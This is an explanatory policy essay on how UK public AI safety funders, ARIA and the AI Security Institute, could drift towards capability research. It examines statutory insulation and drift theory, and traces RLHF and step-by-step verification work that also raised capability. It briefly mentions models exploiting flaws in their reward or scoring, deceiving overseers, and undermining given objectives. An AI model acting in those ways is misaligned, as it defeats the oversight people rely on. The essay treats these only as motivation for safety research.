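# When AI safety research also advances AI capability: can an insulated public agency keep its safety focus?

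## Public alignment research and how it can drift from within

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour of their own. AI companies do much of it. Governments also pay for some, because the public suffers if a powerful system misbehaves, and because a company rushing to release a product has an incentive to stop looking for faults too early. In Britain, two public bodies fund it: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute (AISI).

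A public alignment agency can lose its safety purpose through political orders or through drift from within, in which its own results, staff and choices lead it away from safety. Many of the methods that alignment researchers invent also help companies build stronger AI. An agency that keeps following its most successful results may therefore find, after some years, that it mostly produces stronger AI.

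### The basic terms

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. On the fund's website, the institute says the money is needed because today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably not good enough for future systems, and small experiments already show signs that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine the objectives people give it. The institute also wrote about this to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 29 November 2026, and Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. According to a transcript that one of the MPs published (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them.

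In that sentence, as throughout the field, "capability" means what an AI system can do across tasks, whether or not it is safe. Writing software and planning a cyberattack are both capabilities.

Three branches of safety research come up repeatedly. The first is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good, but people can't tell how the model reaches an answer just by looking at those numbers. Researchers try to work this out, for instance by finding a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear when the model gives an answer it has no basis for.

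An evaluation tests what a model can do or is inclined to do, such as whether it can help a novice culture a dangerous virus or whether it will lie to its user to get a task done. Oversight methods let people, or AI systems helping them, judge and correct a model's work, including work too hard to check directly. For example, a person cannot read a hundred thousand lines of new code in an afternoon, but may be able to judge the twenty lines that a second model has flagged as suspicious.

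Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds and occasionally invents a policy. A safety researcher builds a checker that flags answers with no basis in the shop's actual terms. The shop can use the checker purely for safety, by holding back flagged answers. It can also have the chatbot draft ten answers and send the one the checker rates highest, or use the checker's verdicts to train the next version to get more answers right the first time. All three uses reduce false promises to customers, and none of them misuses the checker. But the last two also make the chatbot better at its job, and the shop may well decide to let it issue refunds by itself.

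When safety research also makes AI more capable in general, researchers call the gain a capability spillover, or sometimes a "capabilities externality". A checker for one shop's refund terms gives only a narrow gain, while a method for building checkers on any subject would give a general one. Spillover isn't bad in itself, since a chatbot that makes up fewer policies is safer. The worry is about relative speed, and people who hold it ask for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capability.

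### ARIA and the AI Security Institute

Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* as a statutory corporation, legally separate from any government department. ARIA funds ambitious science and is supposed to tolerate failure. It was modelled on the American defence research agency now known as DARPA and started with £800m, as Hebden reported in *UK government formally establishes ARIA as an independent body*. In *Looking beyond what exists today to the breakthroughs we'll need tomorrow*, ARIA says it has to earn its independence through accountability to its board, which scrutinises its strategy, and to Parliament. AI safety is only one of its subjects. Most of its work on the subject falls under a £59m programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*, that seeks mathematical guarantees that software and control systems produced by AI are correct.

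AISI is part of the government proper. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its best-known job is testing the most advanced models before companies release them. The AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that it had over a hundred technical experts. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120m, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

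AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, a weakness that policy writers Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

Until the summer of 2026 AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham then broke up. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists AISI among the functions moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. The people who test AI for danger therefore now share a department with the people who promote its use. ARIA doesn't share a department with such a team, but it has links to AISI and industry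 through the Alignment Project, which it backs alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

### The renaming of 2025

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and a good deal about economic growth.

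How much the institute changed is disputed. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and ten days later the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. But *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, from the trade outlet eWeek, called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to what it saw as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

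The critics' case looks weak on alignment research. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee, acknowledged that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI has run the Alignment Project under its new name, and it still invites proposals on "AI security and safety" in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The critics have a stronger case about bias, which the institute no longer covers, and about the growth language that now surrounds its work.

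How the change was made matters more here than how large it was. "I have therefore instructed the Institute", Kyle wrote in the same letter, about testing models from every country, open or closed. If the renaming was drift, it came from above. A named minister ordered it on a known date, gave reasons in public, and could expect questions from MPs. Orders from above can also push an agency towards safety. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for international guardrails to keep humans in control of AI and gave AISI the job of publishing proposed standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

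### How drift from within proceeds

Drift from within has no such date. Suppose an agency that ministers cannot direct has paid for a method, similar to the refund checker, for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. The agency wanted to help people catch a model whose arguments look sound but aren't.

The method works, and AI companies then find that training a model on the method's verdicts also makes the model better at mathematics and programming. People at the agency see this as good news, and in a way it is, because engineers with no stake in the agency's reputation have confirmed that the method detects real mistakes.

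Next, outsiders want more of it. Companies ask for a faster version, and a ministry asks whether British start-ups could sell it. None of them needs bad motives, as a real proposal for AISI shows. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to anchor a British industry in AI assurance, the business of checking for customers that AI systems do what they should. They would build on Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use, and they cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. More independent checking might make AI much safer. But part of their argument is about jobs and market size, which would be equally good reasons to support an industry unrelated to safety. They also concede that the plan would take AISI beyond its remit and so would need "a conscious political decision".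 An agency at arm's length from ministers could take up a similar proposal by itself if its legal remit were broad enough.

After that, the agency's idea of success begins to shift. It has to report something each year, and it can count downloads, hours saved and the companies that have adopted its method, but not the deceptions by future models that the method will foil. So the annual report fills up with adoption figures, probably without anyone having decided that adoption is now the goal.

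The new measure then influences which projects are chosen next. Programme managers prefer proposals with users already waiting, and applicants model their proposals on the last round's winners. Researchers who like building products join, while those who came to work on a slow theoretical problem with no customers return to universities. The new projects yield more results that outsiders want, and the cycle repeats from this new starting point.

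Each of these moves is easy to defend on its own, and the word "safety" can stay in the mission statement throughout. The sequence can also stop at any point. Drift begins when the agency changes what it counts as success, and it takes hold when the agency allocates funding by the new standard. A useful result and outside interest aren't enough, because an agency can know that its method is popular in industry and still choose projects by the old standard.

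### Telling drift from ordinary adaptation

Research agencies ought to change direction at times, because a funder that tolerates failure must be able to drop failed work, and AI moves so fast that a five-year-old plan is likely to be a bad one. A new direction is therefore not evidence of drift, and neither is a capability spillover or a long list of industrial users. Four other things provide better evidence.

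The reason for a change is one sign of whether the agency is adapting or drifting. A change points to adaptation if the agency made it after learning something about the danger or finding that an assumption behind the old plan was false. The evidence is stronger if the agency had written that assumption down beforehand. A change made for uptake, growth or the interest of partners points to drift. Stated reasons are weak evidence, though, because agencies write them afterwards and can find a safety rationale for almost any change.

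The criteria of success are harder to misrepresent, because they are recorded in dated documents that anyone can compare. Readers can check whether a project could now meet the agency's criteria without improving safety. For example, if the agency judges a testing tool only by its number of users, the tool could succeed without helping people understand dangerous models any better. If such a project would have failed under the old criteria but passes under the new ones, the case for drift is strong.

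The agency may have dropped a question because its researchers answered it, found it hopeless, or saw somebody else take it over, all of which count as adaptation. Dropping a question suggests drift when everyone still thinks it is important, nobody is working on it, and there is no explanation. When Kyle took bias away from AISI, he gave the acceptable reason that other programmes in his department were dealing with it. That reason needs checking again now that the department no longer exists.

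Finally, a safety agency could ask whether anyone else would have paid for its new projects. AISI's Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, already asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. If companies would fund the agency's projects for profit, public money adds little safety, unless a company would have kept the results secret and the agency publishes them.

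These four can conflict, and then the verdict is a matter of degree. The hardest cases arise when the danger moves into an area that already has customers. Burnham told MPs that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. With attacks rising like that, a safety researcher and a software company can want the same defensive tool. An agency that turns to cybersecurity, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI, may be adapting to the danger or drifting from its safety focus, and its choices would look the same either way. A later decision in which the motives conflict, such as whether to fund an important safety question that has no customers, would show which it was.

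## What statutory insulation prevents and what it leaves open

ARIA needed no minister's approval to turn Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity because it has statutory insulation, which means provisions in an Act that keep ministers from directing an agency's choice of research. Whether such provisions also limit drift that starts inside the agency depends on what the agency is free to choose and who inside it chooses.

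### ARIA's functions and duties

Under section 2 of the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA may conduct scientific research, "develop and exploit scientific knowledge", and collect, share, publish and advance that knowledge. It can do the work itself or fund others to do it, in Britain or abroad, through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. Science here includes technology and the social sciences. This list probably covers any AI research project.

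The word "exploit" matters most for capability spillovers. The government's explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* give it a commercial meaning. ARIA can build prototypes, bring products to market, take a stake in a company it has worked with on basic research, and keep supplying technical help once the product is on sale. If ARIA had funded the method of finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, it could lawfully publish it, license it to an AI company, or buy shares in a start-up that sells it. The notes also list "spillover benefits" among the things ARIA can salvage from failed projects. The phrase was meant to cover partial solutions with wider uses, but it would also cover a capability gain from an alignment project that missed its own goal.

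Section 2(6) is the nearest thing in the Act to a statement of purpose. ARIA "must have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic growth or another economic benefit, through scientific innovation and invention, or through a better quality of life in the UK "(or in the United Kingdom and elsewhere)". ARIA must therefore consider these benefits, but it may decide that other things matter more. The word "or" loosens the duty further, because ARIA can rely on whichever benefit suits a project.

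Parliament therefore didn't oblige ARIA to pursue growth. An alignment project with no commercial prospects is lawful, since preventing a serious AI accident would protect the quality of life in Britain and elsewhere. But a project that only makes models more capable is lawful too, and it fits more obviously, under growth or innovation. Parliament ranked neither kind of project above the other and named no safety purpose in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. That is unsurprising, because ministers wanted long-term money for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" ideas and hoped to cement Britain's position as a science superpower. ARIA itself later chose AI safety as one of its subjects.

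A second document gives slightly more weight to commerce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT's) *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency was to work with the department, then its sponsor, asks ARIA to have "particular regard" for how intellectual property from its research will benefit the UK's prosperity and security. The updated version, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), adds a sentence from April 2023 under which ARIA will also have regard to its projects contributing to climate targets. So officials and ARIA can add a purpose without going back to Parliament. The agreement has no equivalent sentence on AI safety. A sentence in the same form would be weak, because the climate sentence applies "without prejudice to ARIA's freedoms".

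### Who chooses the projects

The Act contains no explicit ban on ministers choosing ARIA's projects, but it protects the agency by giving them no general power to direct it. Ministers can give ARIA directions only in the interests of national security.

DSIT and ARIA explicitly agreed in their framework agreement that the programme portfolio "will be set by ARIA, not ministers" and that people with technical expertise would allocate money to projects. But the agreement conveys no legal powers or responsibilities, and the two sides only undertook to operate within its terms. BEIS, the business department that sponsored ARIA before DSIT existed, made a similar promise in an agreement with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under that *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, ARIA has no obligation to respond to government priorities.

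Ministers still have some influence over ARIA through appointments and money. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on any grounds the Secretary of State "considers appropriate". Non-executives must outnumber the executives, whom the chair appoints. According to ARIA's *Candidate Brief Non-Executive Directors*, a non-executive serves five years, and ministers decide whether to offer a second term. Ministers can also attach conditions to ARIA's grant. These typically concern financial management, according to the explanatory notes, but section 4 of the Act doesn't limit them to that. A minister who wanted ARIA to do more commercial AI could therefore appoint sympathetic people, but changing ARIA's work this way would take years, whereas Peter Kyle could simply instruct AISI.

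MPs and peers have softer influence, since ARIA must report to Parliament every year and its chief executive appears before committees. In September 2026 the chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, defended ARIA's partnerships with American firms to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that she told peers the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science firms in the UK was "not only Aria's responsibility". One hearing is thin evidence, but it concerned an issue that the statute covers. Peers who worry that Britain will lose the economic benefit can cite section 2(6), but no clause would support a complaint that an alignment programme had become a capability programme.

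### Bureaucratic and coalitional drift

Political scientists have long studied a more general form of this problem. Legislators set up agencies because they lack the time and expertise to make every decision themselves. The officials they appoint may then make policies the legislators didn't want. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rulemaking deadlines in American agencies, calls this bureaucratic drift, a term from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle.

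Lawmakers can't watch everything an agency does. Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that lawmakers can instead fix in advance whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must record and who carries the burden of proof. The groups the law was meant to help then learn early about a change of direction and can object before it is final. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), by the same three writers, opens with a case from 1977. Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency make rules on air pollution quite informally, but that year it began to require a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's intentions and the reasons for its decisions.

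Murray Horn and Shepsle replied in the same law journal in 1989 that the remedy had a drawback. The politicians who pass a law eventually lose power, and an agency that responds readily to them will also respond to their successors, who may want something else. Shepsle's *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency* (1992) distinguishes bureaucratic drift, in which the agency changes the policy, from coalitional drift, in which later politicians change it. Close political control restrains officials but also lets whoever wins the next election redirect the agency. Insulation protects the agency from the next government but leaves officials freer to pursue their own aims.

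Politicians who expect to lose office therefore have a reason to insulate what they have built. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, De Figueiredo (1997) describes this as the standard scholarly view but objects that it ignores crucial variation.

Kyle's renaming of AISI, which the previous government founded, looks like coalitional drift to those who think the institute really changed. Drift from within is close to bureaucratic drift, which means departure from what lawmakers wanted. But Parliament wanted ambitious science from ARIA and expressed no wish about alignment, so ARIA could give up AI safety without departing from its Act. ARIA's own staff wrote the safety purpose, which belongs to a programme rather than to the Act.

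ARIA also lacks most of the procedures that McCubbins and colleagues recommended. It decides its own procedure and is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the usual public procurement rules. The government intended this, and DSIT called ARIA a flagship of its "agenda to cut bureaucracy". ARIA does publish who receives its programme funding, and the state auditor can examine whether it gets value for money. Outsiders can therefore see fairly well where the money goes, but they have less information about why ARIA preferred one line of research to another.

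It is uncertain how much an agency's structure affects its behaviour. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, covered 50 structural features of 321 American federal agencies and found, as the theory predicts, that agencies insulated from political review were less likely to comply with statutory requirements. But *Agency Design and Political Control*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, warns that there is "virtually no empirical scholarship" linking an agency's design to its behaviour. An agency's structure rarely changes, so researchers can rarely compare the same agency before and after a change, and the outputs of different agencies are hard to compare with each other. Most of this literature is also about American agencies that regulate or spend, rather than a British research funder.

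### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when insulation is worth having. Research policies lie on a line from 0 (only safety) to 10 (only capability). The founders, who first gave the agency its safety purpose, want 2 because they accept that some capability research is useful. Left to itself, the agency drifts to 5. A later minister will want 8 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise.

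If the agency is insulated, policy ends up at 5, which is 3 points from what the founders wanted. If the minister is in control, policy ends up 6 points away with probability *p* and where they wanted it the rest of the time, so the average distance is 6*p*. Insulation is better on average when 3 is less than 6*p*, or when *p* is above one half, so the founders should insulate the agency only if they think a minister who wants 8 is more likely than not.

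Suppose the founders insulate the agency and also write a ceiling of 3 into its charter. The agency prefers 5 but has to stop at 3, only 1 point from where the founders wanted it.

| Chance that the minister wants 8 | Average distance from the founders: minister in control | Insulated agency | Insulated agency with a ceiling at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
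| 80% | 4.8 | 3 | 1 |

The ceiling beats plain insulation whatever the minister is like. It also beats ministerial control unless *p* is below one sixth, and founders who could trust future ministers that much would hardly need a charter.

The threshold of one half comes from the numbers chosen. In general, it is the distance the agency drifts divided by the distance the hostile minister would move it. If the agency drifted only to 3, insulation would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one sixth, and if it drifted to 7, *p* would have to be above five sixths. Drift builds up over the years, so the case for insulation is stronger when an agency is young and still has its first staff than it is ten years later. The threshold also falls if the founders mind a large departure much more than a small one. If they square the distances before averaging, they compare 9 with 36*p*, and the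 threshold is one quarter.

It also matters who can lift the ceiling. If it is in a document that ministers can rewrite, a minister in control who wants 8 will rewrite it, so the founders need insulation to protect the ceiling. If Parliament puts the ceiling in an Act that binds ministers too, even the hostile minister can only go to 3. The average distance under ministerial control is then *p*, which is never more than 1, and insulation no longer adds anything in this example. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a related point in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, arguing that specific mandates and fixed, time-bounded rules can partly substitute for protecting American regulators' board members from dismissal.

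All of this assumes that the founders were right. If the danger has changed, and the founders would have chosen 5 had they known, then the insulated agency's preferred position is now the right one, and the ceiling holds policy 2 points short of it. Some theory supports this reading of a change of direction as adaptation. The abstract of a talk in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes a model of policy-making in a changing world, where fixed statutes gradually stop having the effects that legislators intended. In the model, agency autonomy combined with a rule that new laws need a large majority makes policy less vulnerable to such change, because the agency can adjust when the legislature can't.

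The line is also a simplification, because any move along it towards capability is a move away from safety, whereas the reasoning method improves both to some degree.

### How insulation can help safety research

The calculation includes only one benefit of insulation, which is keeping a bad minister out. Insulation can also indirectly help an agency that wants to keep to its safety purpose.

One benefit is that ARIA can refuse when a ministry asks whether British start-ups could sell the reasoning method, whereas an institute inside government is in a poor position to say no. Nobody can order ARIA to exploit the spillover for growth. Section 2 of the Act also lets it attach conditions when it gives a grant or licenses a result. People who know why they funded the research therefore still decide what happens to a capability gain.

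The other benefit is time. Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure, which fits much theoretical alignment work. DSIT and the Treasury also made practical concessions. ARIA needed only one business case for the whole of its first multi-year budget, and funding contentious research doesn't by itself trigger the special approval required for "contentious" spending. The Treasury also let ARIA pay 24 senior people above the usual thresholds for ten years. Twenty of those posts are for programme managers, scientific staff or unit heads, so ARIA has some chance of keeping researchers whom an AI company would like to hire.

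An agency that had to justify itself in every annual spending round would find it much harder to support a question with no customers. So insulation probably does slow drift when outsiders start asking for more of a useful result. But although ARIA is permitted to refuse and to wait, nothing obliges it to do either. It also has its own reasons for wanting visible results. Looking back on the year in which it launched its first seven programmes, ARIA called impact a "critical measure of success" and hoped that the programmes would create "entirely new markets and industries". Its formal ten-year review is due in 2032, the first year in which ministers can dissolve it.

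### Programme directors and researchers

With ministers kept out of these decisions, much of the choice falls to a few individuals. The Act lets ARIA delegate any of its functions to a single member of staff. In practice, the important people are its programme directors, who are scientists and engineers hired to design and run one programme each. They have budgets of around £50 million, according to Venture Café Edinburgh's *High Risk, High Reward* (2026), the notice for an ARIA recruitment event. ARIA promises them "creative control" in a job advertisement, and in its 2026 call for applicants it describes them as setting the direction and actively steering their portfolios. A director who cares about a slow alignment question can therefore keep it going without having to persuade a committee of sceptics, but can drop it almost as easily after coming to care more about adoption.

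According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, these directors usually serve three years, with a possible two more, and then go back to their fields. Fisher, who worked under the same system at DARPA, says that a time limit "accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". ARIA adds that the limit makes directors cut projects that aren't working and commit more to promising leads.

Parliament allowed ARIA to wait a decade or more for results, but the people who spend its money have three to five years to demonstrate progress. That sounds healthy for most science, but in alignment research it matters which work looks promising after eighteen months. A checker that improves a model's programming can raise test scores within weeks, while work on a theory of how to tell whether some future model is deceiving its overseers may have little to show after three years, even if it is going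 well.

Short terms also make it harder to keep a purpose that isn't written into law. David "davidad" Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI for almost three years, then handed it to Nora Ammann, who took charge as it turned to cybersecurity. Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start as its science and technology lead, so she knew its original purpose well, but the next successor may not. ARIA's chief executives can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Within about a decade, everyone who remembers why ARIA took up AI safety could be gone, and a newcomer who consulted the Act would find mention of growth, innovation and quality of life, but not of AI safety.

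But a change of director could also help. Someone who has spent ten years on a plan is often the last to admit that it has failed, and ARIA's deputy chief executive, Pippy James, says that "the enemy of ARIA is stasis". If AI has made the original plan obsolete, a new director may see this sooner.

Directors' future job prospects also matter. Many of the best-paid jobs in AI are at companies that build models, and a director who wants one has a reason to fund work those companies admire. This needn't involve dishonesty, since people easily come to believe that the work their field rewards is the most important. Not every director is drawn to such jobs, though. Suraj Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's programme on computing hardware, previously ran a spin-out company where long-term impact had to compete with near-term profit, and took the ARIA job partly for the "creative freedom".

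The researchers ARIA funds face similar incentives, usually with less security. They need publications, further grants and eventually another job. A capability gain shows up in a test score, whereas an alignment researcher's reputation depends more on the opinion of a small group of colleagues. Given two equally interesting ways to follow up a result, most researchers would choose the one that would also impress an employer or an investor. Statutory insulation doesn't affect this choice, because it governs only what ministers can do to ARIA.

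Some researchers accept lower pay and slower recognition because they think advanced AI is dangerous. An agency could look for such people when it hires and awards grants. ARIA is free to do so, but it has to make that choice again in each round of recruitment, with a different set of directors each time.

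## Oversight methods that also make models more capable

In oversight research, the same work has often both reduced danger and impressed employers. Researchers at AI companies developed learning from human feedback and step-by-step supervision partly to give people more control over what a model learns. Both methods also made models more useful or more accurate at ordinary tasks, so companies had enough reason to want them even without the safety benefit.

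### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get a higher one. This works well for a video game, which has a score, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table. With a rough rule, the system may find a way to score highly without cleaning anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems' objectives won't match human values. They wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise as well done but can't necessarily demonstrate.

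In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks. The system then trains on the reward model's scores as if they were scores in a game, and people compare new clips of its behaviour. They have to keep comparing clips as the system trains, because otherwise it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

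Nobody has to give a clip a score. If the reward model assigns clip A a total reward of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, it predicts the person's choice like this:

*P*(person prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the two rewards are equal, the prediction is 50%. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, it is 73%. If the person then picks B, training narrows the gap between the two rewards. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

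The reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that training needs. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues presented this in 2017 as a way to make human oversight practical, but there was already some capability gain. On some tasks, systems that learned from people's choices outperformed systems trained on the task's true score, perhaps because people's judgements guided them better on the way to the goal.

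Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used the method on GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of web pages, not to follow instructions, and it often made things up or ignored what users asked for. The researchers hired 40 contractors to help correct this. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

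The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

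Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models, and nearly half were requests to write something. This helps explain why a method for conveying human intentions also made the model more useful. Contractors comparing two answers consider whether they are relevant and well written as well as honest and harmless, and the reward model learns from all of these judgments. Someone who asks for a short story wants a good one, and for most everyday requests like this, a model that does what its user intends is a better product.

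It is less clear that capability rose in the strict sense. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original web-page training back in. GPT-3 could also do many of the same things as InstructGPT if prompted carefully. Human feedback therefore seems mainly to have made existing abilities easier to use. But an ability that only experts can get a model to show is hard to sell, so the test scores understate the commercial gain.

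### Christiano's defence and the replies

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Within two months the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Some people who worry about advanced AI concluded that RLHF had sped up its development. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

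Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built and studied the basic solutions. More ambitious oversight methods also use the ingredients of those solutions, especially a reward learned from judgements that are expensive to collect. Christiano thought the spillover into capability was small because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits, and safety researchers were a small fraction of the people advancing AI. Holding RLHF back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

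One commenter replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, easy chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models already were. They disagreed less after the commenter explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano could accept an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money would go to companies racing to build the most powerful systems.

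They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the models. OpenAI had sold two similar models, one trained to imitate the outputs that people rated highest and the other trained against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. That is weak evidence that human feedback mattered little, because both models learned from human ratings and may have differed in other ways. In the InstructGPT study, which provides a cleaner comparison, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version that had only imitated written answers. The contractors' preference doesn't show, however, how many customers OpenAI would have lost without RLHF.

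Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it also means that companies' eventual adoption of a method doesn't excuse its spillover. If developing RLHF early was valuable for safety, it also did real harm by bringing forward the commercial benefits.

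### Checking each step of the reasoning

With RLHF, people usually judge a whole answer. In mathematics, a model may reach the right result through a mistake in its working, and feedback on the final answer alone then rewards the mistake. The safety concern is that a model trained only on outcomes might learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Feedback on each step instead rewards reasoning that people have approved.

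*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, compared the two kinds of feedback. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and separate models, called verifiers here, scored them. The final-answer verifier learned from an automatic check of whether each answer was right. The step verifier learned from labels written by people. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all the data, stopped at the first mistake. They labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly gave them incorrect solutions that the current step verifier had rated highly, because those exposed its errors.

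*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) formally defines both kinds of verifier. A final-answer verifier takes the question and the whole solution and gives one probability that the final answer is correct. A step verifier takes the question and the steps so far and gives the probability that the latest step is correct. To score a complete solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together. Five steps rated at 95% each give a score of 77%, but lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 16%.

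The researchers then had the first model write many solutions to each problem and let a verifier choose one. The step verifier's choices were right on 78.2% of 500 problems held back from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The final-answer verifier did only slightly better than a simple majority vote among the answers. The researchers also used questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to have been in the models' original training data:

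| How the solution was chosen | Correct on 234 recent exam questions |
|---|---|
| Step verifier | 72.9% |
| Final-answer verifier | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

The two verifiers were trained on very different data, so this comparison isn't entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the verifiers saw identical solutions and only the feedback differed. To save money, they used the large step verifier instead of people to label the solutions. Step-by-step feedback produced the better verifier at every amount of data tested. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final accuracy on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the smaller amount of step feedback in the earlier study.

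The whole gain in these experiments came from choosing better among the model's attempted solutions, as the online shop could do with its refund checker. The model that wrote the solutions didn't improve. Lightman and colleagues called training that model against the verifier "a natural next step", but left that to others.

The researchers openly welcomed the capability gain. They wrote that the safer method had a "negative alignment tax" because it also performed better, and that this would make companies more likely to adopt it. They released all the labels to encourage alignment research, but anyone could also use them to make a model better at mathematics.

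### What became of trained verifiers

Later researchers used step verifiers largely to improve models' mathematics, and their main complaint was that human labels cost too much. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces several cheaper substitutes back to Lightman and colleagues' labels. Math-Shepherd has a model finish a solution many times from a given step, and counts the step as good if most attempts reach the right answer. OmegaPRM speeds up this kind of labelling with a search over possible continuations, and RL Tango trains its step verifier directly on whether final answers are right. *LeanPRM* itself takes labels from software that checks formal proofs.

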